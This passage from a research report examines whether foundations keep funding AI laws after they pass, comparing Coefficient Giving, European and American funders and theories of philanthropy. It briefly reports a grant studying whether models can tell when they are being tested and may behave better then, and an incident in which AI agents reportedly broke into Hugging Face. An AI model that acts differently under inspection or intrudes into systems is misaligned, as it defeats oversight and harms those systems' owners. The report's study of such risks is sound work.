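Implementation makes up 1.5% of the money in this sample. The share rises to 18% without the two largest grants, to Redwood and for Epoch's general support, so the percentage is a poor guide to Coefficient's spending as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* counts more than 480 grants from its AI fund. The sample was deliberately chosen to include work on standards and auditing, not drawn at random, which probably makes implementation look more common than it is.

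The three implementation grants are small and fairly old. In 2021 Open Philanthropy supported the "development and implementation" of AI standards at the University of California, Berkeley. It made another grant for risk frameworks and standards in February 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which copies the grant record. The $200,000 grant followed that May (Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*). Standards can turn a vague legal duty into something an inspector can check, but companies also use many standards voluntarily, so some of this work may not have been connected to any law.

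Several of the other awards could help enforcement later. The Illinois team is studying zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. As Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign* explains, an auditor could use one to verify a company's claim about a model without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, could help a regulator notice an undeclared data centre. Counting the Illinois and Epoch AI awards as implementation would raise implementation's share to about 7%.

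GovAI's grant funded research and training for people entering the field, according to Longterm Wiki, so some trainees may end up working for regulators. Evans's team tested whether models can identify facts about their own situation (Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*). That may matter for inspections, because a model that can detect a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use.

General support is harder to classify than project grants. Stan reports that Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This is close to what an outside inspector would do, but nobody could tell that from a grant labelled as AI safety research. Such support can also continue over time. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026.

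Auditing also has a new organisation, AVERI, founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage. It wants independent auditors to examine the most powerful models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from Coefficient and others by January 2026 and hoped to reach $13 million to pay 14 staff for two years. Brundage calls it a think tank and expects accounting firms or start-ups to carry out most of the audits. Coefficient's grant therefore pays mainly for policy ideas about how to check on companies.

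None of the nine award descriptions mentions the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Helping to write or apply the code would clearly be implementation. Some grantees may have used general support for this work, but if Coefficient has made a large grant specifically for the code, it isn't easy to find.

Safety funders other than Coefficient have also paid for implementation. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard where officials can compare the results of AI tests. The coalition built a common format for these results, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted. Founders Pledge also warns that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened, and that building the capacity to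 test models is worthless if governments dismantle the institutions that use it. Funders of accountability work make a similar argument about digital rights laws.

The lack of enforcement grants is not surprising, because until 2026 there was little safety law to enforce. Grants made in 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test of whether safety funders are willing to pay for enforcement.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

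Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. These included work on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Berger (2024) told grantees and other donors about the decision in *An update from Good Ventures*.

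In the discussion below the announcement, Moskovitz said that energy, attention and political influence were "more finite than capital", and that he no longer wanted to answer for grants he wasn't convinced by. He also worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was mainly about conscious machines. He did not say that any of the causes had succeeded or that a law had made the work unnecessary.

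Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the effects in January 2025. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed work that Good Ventures had stopped funding:

- many think tanks close to the Republican Party
- research on digital minds and on regulating explosive economic growth
- organisations in the rationality community, such as Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong
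- outreach to high school students

Todd estimated that these groups could apply only to funders that held about a quarter of the field's money. He had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its latest grants, and thought the excluded groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as promising as others to win funding there. The fund gave out more than $19 million, above its target of $5–15 million, and still could not fill all the funding gaps. Todd was well placed to see those gaps, but his percentages are guesses, and he was writing to persuade donors to give.

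One of the gaps Todd described matters for the enforcement of European law. Many think tanks outside the United States, probably more than 20 by his estimate, did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation. The EU has some of the strongest rules on powerful models, so the groups best placed to work on enforcing them may be reluctant to take money from the largest safety funder. More European donors might solve that problem, but a bigger budget at Coefficient won't.

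In October 2025, after Todd wrote, Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and began to consider right-of-centre AI policy work case by case, although its update described this as not a huge change. The same month, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) urged other donors to enter the field. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before.

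Some of the groups Todd worried about have found money. He thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving too little to technical non-profits such as FAR.AI. In 2025, FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments from Coefficient and several other funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, announced Lightcone Commons in 2026 with Moskovitz among its first donors, even though Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone itself.

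Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had in mind. In November 2026, Coefficient announced that Good Ventures was speeding up its giving. A donor can therefore leave some causes while its total spending stays level or grows, so its overall budget is a poor guide to what any one group can expect.

### The dispute over present harms

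Coefficient's rules exclude most work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased software rejecting job applicants. Its AI governance call excluded projects without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks", so even a strong complaint about hiring software would not have qualified. Critics say that AI safety funding diverts attention from the people harmed in these ways. But accountability groups never had this money, so it was not taken from them.

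Defenders of AI safety funding reply that it addresses different risks and adds to other funding rather than replacing it. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists took the subject seriously. Its donors' other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if they spent less on AI safety, more of the money would probably go to malaria programmes than to digital rights lawyers.

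Recent figures support this reply. As its AI budget grew, Coefficient promised another $3.5 billion for charities that GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for work on malaria (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Including this year's grants, it has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028. AI safety doesn't seem to have taken money from Coefficient's other causes, let alone from foundations with different donors.

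But new money for one kind of work can make another kind harder, because both need some of the same people. Berger writes in his letter that Coefficient is considering higher pay to compete with AI companies for staff, and expects to help other AI safety organisations do the same. European civil society groups already have trouble finding technologists. A specialist who can test a model for dangerous abilities could often learn to test hiring software too, and a small consumer group can't match a well-funded safety organisation's salary. Competition for staff seems a more plausible way for safety money to hurt accountability work than a foundation moving a grant from one to the other.

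Media attention may be another. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a non-profit close to the AI safety movement will spend that sum on coverage of AI, which is 20 times what the Pulitzer Center received from Humanity AI's pool to train journalists. The critics would have a point if most of the stories were about distant dangers and newsrooms dropped their reporting on discrimination. But the money could also pay for reporting on present harms, and a newspaper that hires its first AI reporter may cover both. Someone could test this by comparing the subjects that funded and unfunded reporters cover over several years.

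### Did any funder switch?

None of the main funders of AI ethics clearly cut that work and moved the money into AI safety, which would be the strongest evidence for the critics. Open Society and Luminate cut back in Europe, but neither seems to have put the money into AI safety.

The Packard Foundation comes closest to having moved money from AI ethics to AI safety. It gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the second grant under democracy, rights and governance, a budget that could have paid for accountability work instead. But the grants are small, the second was half the size of the first, and nothing suggests that Packard cut an ethics grant to fund them. Packard also joined Humanity AI in the same period, so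 it seems to have added safety to its interests without giving up ethics.

Some funding also moves in the other direction. In June 2026 Coefficient invited proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a budget of $10–30 million for research, policy development, implementation and building up the field. The call was not for new AI tools, and it came from outside Coefficient's programme on catastrophic risks. The upper figure is 3% of the $1 billion expected for AI safety, but even the lower figure is several times what the European AI & Society Fund granted for implementation and accountability in 2025.

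There are clearer signs that AI safety has displaced funding for other catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund put about $29 million of the $34 million it allocated in 2025 into AI, and it seems to have supported a broader mix in earlier years, including work on nuclear war. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to reduce several kinds of catastrophic risk, is being replaced by a fund for AI. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will for now support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. Its managers say they see fewer opportunities in those fields and have little expertise in them. Groups working on nuclear war and pandemics are therefore the most likely to have lost grants to AI safety.

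## Why funders move on, comparing the cases

The table compares the seven cases. A sign of an enforcement gap in the last column doesn't mean that funders caused it.

| Case | Law | Who left or stayed | Where the money went | Reason given | Sign of an enforcement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American health reform | Affordable Care Act (ACA), 2010 | Campaign donations collapsed; many health foundations stayed | Mostly outreach and enrolment | The campaign had planned to close | Under 10% of surveyed funders named monitoring as a main activity |
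| American AI ethics | No broad federal law | The 2017 fund ended; anti-bias grants levelled off; Humanity AI arrived | Research and public education | The fund had spent its money | No enforcement among Humanity AI's first 11 grants |
| Luminate and Open Society in Europe | Data and platform laws; AI Act still to come | Both cut back; Luminate later gave $1 million for AI work | Largely other regions | Sharper focus; EU money for rights work | Some groups needed stopgap grants |
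| European data and platform law | GDPR and Digital Services Act | Digital Freedom Fund and Civitates stayed | Lawsuits, complaints and monitoring | Laws fall short without outside monitoring | Digital Freedom Fund could support 18% of applications |
| New York City hiring software | Local Law 144, 2021 | Campaign's funders unknown; some foundations paid for monitoring | Research on compliance | None found | Two complaints in two years |
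| EU AI Act | AI Act, 2024 | European AI & Society Fund stayed | Implementation, accountability, then narratives | "The job is not done" | 325 proposals for 15 grants |
| Coefficient Giving | Few AI safety laws before 2026 | Total giving grew; its main donor dropped some small causes | Technical research, policy ideas, new organisations | Importance, neglectedness, tractability | No enforcement in a sample of nine awards |

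The foundations in these cases left on dates that had little to do with legislation, and none clearly cut its work on a law because the law had passed. Those that stayed funded research or outreach more readily than enforcement. The timing of the departures and the preference for research and outreach may have different causes.

### Strategy reviews and new leaders

Fixed strategy cycles best explain when the funders left. Luminate reviewed its priorities three years after its launch, the 2017 AI ethics fund spent what it had, and Atlantic was going to close regardless of what Congress did. Cao Yu and colleagues found that a fixed end date can make a foundation focus on what should outlast it, but can also create "a false sense of closure". A representative of the Hazen Foundation, which supports community organising, asked what "the calendar of social change" was and said they didn't know.

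A strategy review explains the timing of a foundation's decision but not its direction. Fondation de France, an umbrella body for more than 900 foundations, planned to make digital transformation one of three main challenges in its five-year strategy, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). The same kind of review that led Luminate to leave domestic work was bringing French money into the field.

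A change of leader can affect that decision. Open Society adopted its new model about six months after Alex Soros became chair. Atlantic is a counterexample, because it renewed some of its health reform grants after its president left. The president had left by June 2012, when Nonprofit Quarterly's *New challenge for health coverage advocates* (2012) asked whether the foundation would renew them. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Community Catalyst Action Fund, Inc* lists $4.7 million for this consumer health group, 68% of it in 2013 and 2015.

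More junior staff matter too. The European AI & Society Fund concluded from its interviews that a foundation needs a "champion" before it will fund work on technology and society. At one foundation, a trustee with an interest in AI had helped pay for two conferences, but the staff had no expertise and were unlikely to go further. A foundation that depends on one enthusiast could stop funding the subject when that person changes jobs, though none of the seven cases shows this happening.

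### Wins that a board can see

Steve McConnell doubted that Atlantic's board would pay for implementation. He told Booth that the board and the founder wanted "big bets" and that health reform "didn't have a home" at the foundation. Funding treated as a bet ends once the result is known, and Atlantic had no department of its own for American health to argue for more money in the next budget.

Research on philanthropy can reinforce this habit. GiveWell's *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act* covers what foundations contributed to the law's passage, so it leaves out implementation, though it notes that many of the same funders went on to lead that work. A board that reads it will learn much more about how to win a vote than about what to fund afterward.

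If boards want results they can attribute to a grant, they would likely still fund some enforcement, but favour lawsuits over the slow compliance checks afterwards. A foundation can trace a court order against Meta to its grantee far more easily than it can trace a vote that hundreds of groups lobbied for. The Digital Freedom Fund's single follow-up grant and the health funders' preference for enrolment over monitoring both fit this prediction.

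This explanation therefore accounts well for what funders choose once a law exists, but less well for why they leave. Neither Luminate nor Open Society claimed a victory when it announced its cuts, and Open Society's president mentioned past achievements only much later.

### Downs and fading attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which societies drop problems they haven't solved. At first, experts know about a problem but the public doesn't. A crisis then alarms people, who believe that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they realise how much a solution would cost. In the fourth stage, interest declines because some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by the changes, and others are bored, often just as a newer issue arrives (Simonpoli, 2023). Finally, the problem enters what Downs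 called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

Downs based the model on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested part of it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. But in the areas where they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of the changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

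American grants to fight racial bias in AI fit Downs's theory best, since funding rose after George Floyd's murder in 2020 and had reportedly slowed by 2023. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had also raised a newer issue by then. The European AI & Society Fund found that the "media frenzy" over ChatGPT helped interest foundations in AI. But a three-year grant made in 2020 would have ended in 2023 even if public attention had stayed the same, so the timing alone can't confirm the theory.

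The ACA fits in a different way. Attention to it never faded, because the House kept voting to repeal the law, and many funders stayed. The AI Act reached Downs's third stage when European leaders began to stress the cost of regulation, but its main pooled fund kept making grants. Coefficient Giving hardly fits, because it entered AI safety before the public took an interest, and its spending has risen along with public attention.

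Endowed foundations also have less reason than other charities to follow the news, because they don't depend on public donations. Fading public attention could affect their grants only through the interests of their staff and trustees, which nobody has measured in these cases.

### Neglected causes, missing skills and new donors

Coefficient is the only funder in the table with an explicit rule that favours neglected problems, and too few safety laws have passed to test whether the rule moves money away from a law after passage. The rule doesn't explain Good Ventures' exits, because Dustin Moskovitz's limited attention and political influence are a reason to have fewer causes of any kind.

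A new law can also create openings for funders. Grantmakers In Health's *Implementing Health Care Reform* (2010) pointed out that state and local foundations could take part in carrying out the ACA even if they had played no role in the campaign to pass it, because much of the work fell to the states.

Lack of expertise better explains why funders avoid enforcement than why they leave, since a foundation without lawyers had none during the campaign either. At the foundation whose trustee had paid for conferences, staff saw AI as "too complicated" and "too technical". Another foundation's programme manager also lacked expertise but planned to hire contractors.

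The work does become more detailed after the debate in principle is over. *Systemic Impact* (Cortez, Wade and Beals, 2026) describes a school voucher programme in Washington, D.C. Late in the drafting, legislators changed "the cost of education" to "the cost of tuition", a one-word change that even a programme officer who knows education policy well could miss. The new wording excluded textbooks, uniforms and other expenses. The Catholic archdiocese that ran many of the schools learned of the change after the law had passed and had to raise $1.2 million from donors.

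A foundation can pay other organisations to work through the details of rules and standards. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* lists €105,120 for ANEC, which represents consumers in the bodies that write European standards. But grantees need the skills to do this work, and most applicants for the Fund's accountability grants proposed softer methods than legal ones.

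New donors explain changes in the shares of AI funding, but not the cuts in Europe. They may also make sudden exits easier. The European AI & Society Fund observed that foundations built on technology fortunes tend to take more direction from their founders and have fewer governance mechanisms. Good Ventures fits this description, because one living donor's doubts were enough to end its support for several causes. But Open Society had a board and decades of experience, and its grantees had no more say than those of Good Ventures.

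### Political risk

Some funders continue despite political risk. Staff at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the largest American health foundation, told Booth that there was "a lot of soul searching" over the ACA, including "Is this too hot?", but the foundation kept supporting implementation. When Republicans tried to repeal the law in 2017, the foundation was "treading carefully", according to Inside Philanthropy's *Never Say Die*, and state health foundations did much of the work to mobilise advocates.

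Opposition can also make a grant seem pointless. Sara Kay, who had worked on health at Atlantic, told Booth about a funder in a strongly Republican state. Advocates there could no longer get meetings with state officials, so the funder paid for objective research instead. The officials ignored that too, and the funder asked Kay, "So what do I fund?" This may be one reason southern funders in the 2014 survey supported advocacy much less often than western ones.

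Among the AI funders, Moskovitz came closest to admitting political risk, in his remark about political influence. Luminate and Open Society didn't mention political risk. But a foundation that left for this reason would have good cause to keep quiet, so their silence is weak evidence that it played no part.

### Patashnik and the erosion of reforms

*Reforms at Risk*, by Brown University political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to the laws themselves after reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that these reforms were for the general public and had no powerful interest groups behind them. Many people benefit but each gains little, while the companies that lose have a lot at stake.

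Such a law erodes when the majority that passed it loses office or changes its mind, and opponents regroup and fight on in the courts, the agencies and the next legislature, where fewer people are watching. A reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the old alliances and gives new groups a reason to defend it, for instance when companies have made investments that depend on it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, warn that a law's design doesn't guarantee this support, because opponents work to prevent it.

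Government programmes are most likely to be changed or ended in their early years. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that they have a 4–5% chance of being changed or ended in each of their first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 34–40% will have been changed or ended by the end of the decade. Most grants for work on a new law end well before then, though these figures come from American federal programmes and may not apply to European regulation.

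The AI Act fits this account closely. The EU adopted it in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *One year on, EU AI Act collides with new political reality* reports that by June 2025 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed that some of the Act's safeguards could be weakened before they applied. Companies could already see the costs, but nobody had yet used the high-risk rules to challenge a rejected job application, so few people had reason to be grateful for the Act. The GDPR was in its eighth year of application when the Commission proposed to loosen it too. Colorado replaced its AI law before the law took effect.

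The ACA is a mixed case. Patashnik points out that Congress repealed several parts of it, including a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. The Medicaid expansion survived in most states and helped save the rest of the law, because patients, hospitals, insurers and state governors had come to depend on it. New York's hiring law fits the pattern less well. The city's own rules let employers decide whether the law covered them, so nobody had to weaken it later.

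Patashnik's theory is about laws, so it doesn't explain why a foundation leaves. Funders could be part of the coalition that drifts away, but the AI Act's erosion began while the European AI & Society Fund was increasing its support. Governments contributed to the Act's problems independently of philanthropy. In September 2025, 31 organisations complained that almost no member state had met the deadline for naming its authorities, according to EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025). Kai Zenner, an EU policy adviser, warned that many states lacked the money and experts to enforce the Act, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*.

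The theory suggests that funders and policy analysts may make the same mistake. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) argue that analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build support afterward. McConnell's board planned the same way.

### What the funders that stayed have in common

Pooling money helps a fund survive the loss of a member, but it doesn't ensure that the fund will be renewed or that it will pay for enforcement. The European AI & Society Fund has worked with 20 funders since 2020, so it is unlikely to close if one foundation leaves after a strategy review. But the 2017 AI ethics fund was also pooled, and it ended because nobody put in more money. Humanity AI is pooled too, and none of its first grants were for enforcement.

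Grant length doesn't clearly separate the two groups either. The California Endowment committed money to the ACA for four years, but the European AI & Society Fund has stayed with the AI Act through grants of one or two years. A long grant matters more to the grantee, who can use it to hire a lawyer on a permanent contract.

The funder's mission seems to matter most. The Digital Freedom Fund exists to support legal action, so it stays in enforcement almost by definition. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is better evidence because it had a choice. It had worked on health coverage since the 1970s and saw the ACA as one means to that end, so its staff felt that supporting implementation was "the most logical thing we could do". Atlantic had no such history and planned less for what came next.

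Luminate ended domestic work in Western Europe but still backs lawsuits there, which shows that how a funder defines its mission can matter more than its loyalty to a place.

### The missing dataset

Seven cases are too few to choose between eight explanations, especially since several explanations can be true of the same foundation. The cases aren't independent, because MacArthur, Luminate and Open Society each appear in more than one. They are also relatively visible. Newspapers report a famous foundation's exit but not a small foundation's decision to stop renewing a €40,000 grant, and funders that publish their grants are easier to study.

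No public dataset seems to sort AI grants by the stage of the law they support, and grant records from health reform show why this is hard. In 2010 Atlantic Philanthropies gave $1.5 million over 36 months to promote consumers' interests in the implementation of health reform. Its grant record, *The Affordable Care Act State Advocacy Fund*, lists the grant under ageing, public policy and lobbying, among other labels. The Ford Foundation's *National Health Law Program* lists a 2014 grant of $550,000 under topics such as education and reproductive health, and mentions implementing the Affordable Care Act only in the sentence describing the grant's purpose.

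Researchers could build a better dataset from such records, foundations' annual reports and American tax filings. They would start with every foundation that had funded AI policy since about 2015, because a list of current funders would leave out those that had stopped. Each grant would need its own row with the funder, recipient, amount, dates, stated purpose and any law it concerned. A second list would show when each law was proposed, passed, applied and amended.

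Two people would then read each description separately and assign it a stage. They could use the five stages from Stachowiak and colleagues and add a sixth for enforcement. Peters and Hogwood did all their own coding and admitted that some decisions were matters of judgement, so measuring how often the two coders agree would be important. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 grants and would have agreed on 40 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the 40 agreements beyond chance by the 60 that were possible beyond chance, which gives 0.67. Most researchers would call that reasonable but not excellent.

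Researchers would need to treat core funding separately, because funders rarely specify which stage of work it supports. They could report a low estimate that counts none of it as enforcement and a high estimate that counts a share based on the grantee's accounts. They would also have to avoid counting money twice when a foundation pays into a pooled fund that then makes a grant.

The timing of payments matters just as much. If Atlantic's $1.5 million were recorded as a single sum, Atlantic would seem to have given heavily in 2010 and then left. If the same money were spread over its 36 months, it would come to $500,000 a year, and the exit would not appear until 2013.

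The last step would be to compare each foundation's spending before and after a law passed with its spending over the same period on a similar issue where no law passed. Suppose a foundation cuts funding for work on a new AI law by 50%, from $4 million to $2 million. If it also cuts funding for an issue without a law by 40%, from $5 million to $3 million, the law's passage can account for only about 10 percentage points of the first cut. The rest probably reflects a smaller budget or a new strategy.

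Even this comparison wouldn't reveal funders' motives. To learn those, researchers would need board papers and confidential interviews with grantees and with foundations that stayed or left.

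## Should funders pay for implementation?

It can be reasonable for a foundation to stop funding work on a law once it passes, because the same money may do more good in the next campaign than in another year of comments on technical standards. There are reasonable arguments for both staying and leaving, and most of them depend on facts about the particular law.

### What outsiders add after the vote

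The simplest argument for continuing to fund work after a law passes is that the law changes little until somebody carries it out. Bellwether (2026), the American non-profit that published *Systemic Impact*, calls implementation the "chasm" between a win and a win that delivers real value. It wants organisations to plan for this work before, during and after a campaign. This is a good reason for somebody to do the work, but not necessarily for a foundation to pay for it, because companies and regulators will deliver some of the compliance without a grant.

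A better reason for funders to stay is that companies keep lobbying after a law passes. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) analysed more than 630,000 American lobbying reports and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills between 1998 and 2012 took place after Congress had passed them. Many laws leave the details to agencies, and firms lobby to settle those details in their own favour, including firms that had not lobbied on the bill before it passed. *Psst, wanna change the law?* (Haeder and Yackee) reports that hundreds of groups lobbied the White House office that reviewed the ACA's regulations.

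In May 2026, the technology sector's 23 biggest spenders on lobbying in Brussels declared a total of €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020 (LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League*, 2026). This count excludes anyone who declares less than €1 million. A wider count from October 2025 put the whole industry's spending at €151 million (Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025), so the lower figure doesn't mean that spending has fallen. The industry had about 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023 (Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). In Washington, 11 technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

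By comparison, the European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, which is about what the 23 biggest spenders spend on lobbying in ten weeks. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance on AI, because the companies' figures cover everything they lobby on and the Fund is only one source of money for civil society. But access is also unequal. The European Commission held five workshops while drafting the Digital Omnibus, and LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants. Meta has since asked for a pause in implementing upcoming digital laws.

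A sceptic could reply that foundations will never match this spending and that lobbying may change less than its cost suggests. *Lobbying for Power*, Kang's study of American energy policy, estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Each dollar had little effect, and competing interests also offset each other's efforts. This offsetting is a reason to keep funding civil society, because if one side stops lobbying after the vote, nothing counters the other side's work. However, Kang studied enactment, and officials writing technical rules may respond to lobbying differently.

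Another reason to stay is that knowledge disappears when a team disbands. The people who negotiated a clause know the reasons for its wording, and a funder that returns three years later has to pay somebody to work out those reasons again. But keeping a whole campaign team would be wasteful. In its 2023 report for the European AI & Society Fund, the Center for AI and Digital Policy rated research a high priority in every phase of the AI Act, and policy expertise a high priority until enforcement begins. A funder could therefore keep funding a few researchers and policy experts through the quiet years and add lawyers as the rules begin to apply.

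Early cases may be the best use of those lawyers, because nobody has yet settled what a new law means. When the EU's Court of Justice interprets a clause, its reading binds national courts in every member state, so one case can matter more than dozens of later complaints. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also expected early wins to inspire other groups, and cited Max Schrems's GDPR cases as an example. But an early defeat has equally wide effects, so a group that rushes a weak case to court may win nothing and leave better prepared claimants with a narrow reading of the law. Funders therefore have good reason to pay for research before a case and to let lawyers drop cases that look weak.

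### The state's duty

Enforcing the law is normally the government's job. For example, New York's RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law and enforce parts of it against large AI developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). If foundations paid outsiders to do this office's work, legislators could give it fewer staff and say that the outsiders were handling the work.

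Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, has made a similar argument about public services. In an interview quoted by the John Locke Foundation (2017), he said that when a government short of money hands its services over to philanthropy, it merely finds another way to "divert the cost". He thought small donations to a local school might be fine, but said a foundation "shouldn't be doing that type of work".

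The California Endowment gave a state department tens of millions of dollars for ACA enrolment, which is close to what Reich objects to. Most grants for enforcing technology law instead go to groups that can gather evidence and file complaints but can't fine a company or order an inspection. Their complaints give the regulator more work, and many good complaints strengthen its case for a bigger budget.

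Funding routine monitoring carries more risk that the state will avoid doing the work itself. New York City's regulator took its list of companies to review from researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, although it could have compiled one itself. A foundation that pays for such lists can also pay someone to press the city council for inspectors. The John Locke Foundation, which favours a smaller state, would rather see private money challenge public provision than support it. Private lawsuits do something similar where the law allows them, because claimants don't have to wait for the regulator to act.

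### Reich's discovery argument

Reich's theory of what foundations are for leads to a deeper objection. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he starts from the idea that large foundations are a strange thing for a democracy to encourage. Voters can't remove their trustees, and they have no customers to lose. American taxpayers also subsidize charitable gifts, at a cost of more than $50 billion in 2016. Reich thinks institutions with so much power and so little accountability need a justification.

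Reich's discovery argument is that foundations can run experiments that governments and companies can't easily run. Governments don't know in advance which policies will work best, and voters tend to punish politicians who spend public money on failures. Companies have to show results sooner, so they can't wait decades for a payoff. Foundations face neither pressure, so they can try risky ideas and wait. When an experiment succeeds, Reich thinks the foundation should hand it over to governments or markets, which have far more money to expand it.

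His main example is Andrew Carnegie, whose philanthropy helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. The programme ended soon afterwards, and the libraries became an ordinary expense for local government. By this standard, a foundation that develops an idea, sees it become law and leaves has done what it should.

But Carnegie gave grants only to towns that committed public money too, usually 10% of the grant every year. New York City passed its hiring law without giving the regulator any new resources, so a funder that left after that vote would have had no one to hand the work to. The discovery argument supports leaving once the government has taken on the work, which may be years after it passes the law.

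Enforcement can also be an experiment, as Bits of Freedom's case against Meta was. Regulators may avoid such cases, as politicians avoid risky programmes, because a public failure looks like wasted money. Reich's theory is therefore a good argument for foundations to fund test cases and new auditing methods, but a much weaker one for funding repeated complaints about the same kind of breach.

Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, defends advocacy on different grounds in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*. He sees advocacy as a major way for citizens to exercise free speech, and argues that it fits with pluralism, the idea that private giving should support goods and views that the state and the market neglect. This could justify funding groups to watch a regulator indefinitely, since a government can't be its own independent critic. In his reply, *Democratic Standards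 for Philanthropy*, Reich accepts that foundations may promote new policies if citizens and officials come to approve of them. He is less sure that pluralism justifies large foundations, because ordinary donors can also support a variety of groups.

Reich also admits that he doesn't know whether foundations make discoveries. Gara LaMarche, a former president of The Atlantic Philanthropies, thinks they tend to avoid risks. This weakens the case for giving up enforcement, because that case depends on the foundation funding bold experiments instead, and a conference on the future of AI would hardly count as one.

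### Weak laws, fast technology and larger risks

Implementing some laws isn't worth the money. If a law's wording lets companies decide whether it covers them, a campaign to amend it will probably achieve more than another study of compliance. But a weak law can still be improved while officials are writing the rules. Stachowiak and colleagues point out that advocates who failed to keep a harmful provision out of a law can use this stage to limit the damage. Colorado was still at this stage in mid-2026. Even after the rules are final, a study of compliance can show what an amendment should change, as it did in New York.

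AI may also develop faster than the law. When the EU began work on the AI Act in 2020, only specialists knew about the kind of model that later powered ChatGPT, and Parliament had to rewrite parts of its draft late in the process. The Center for AI and Digital Policy concluded that AI policy can't be a "set it and forget it" process, and that groups need enough technical expertise to keep up. That is a fair reply for laws that deal with outcomes, such as a right to complain about discrimination, which is useful whatever software the employer buys. But a detailed test for one type of model may be obsolete before anyone has used it in a case, so funders should be more reluctant to pay for work on such tests.

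The hardest objection to answer in general terms is that a different problem matters more. A funder who believes advanced AI could kill millions of people may not want to spend anything on regulating hiring software. But how large a harm to address and which stage of the law to fund are separate choices, and a simple calculation shows how they interact.

### A worked example

Suppose full compliance with a law would be worth 100 units of benefit, and a foundation can make one grant. The grant could fund a campaign that raises a new law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, with 20% compliance expected if the law passes. Or it could raise compliance with an existing law by 5 percentage points, though that law has only a 50% chance of surviving. These numbers are invented.

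| Use of the grant | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a new law | 5% × 20% × 100 | 1 |
| Compliance with an existing law | 5% × 50% × 100 | 2.5 |
| Campaign for a new law on a harm ten times as large | 5% × 20% × 1,000 | 10 |

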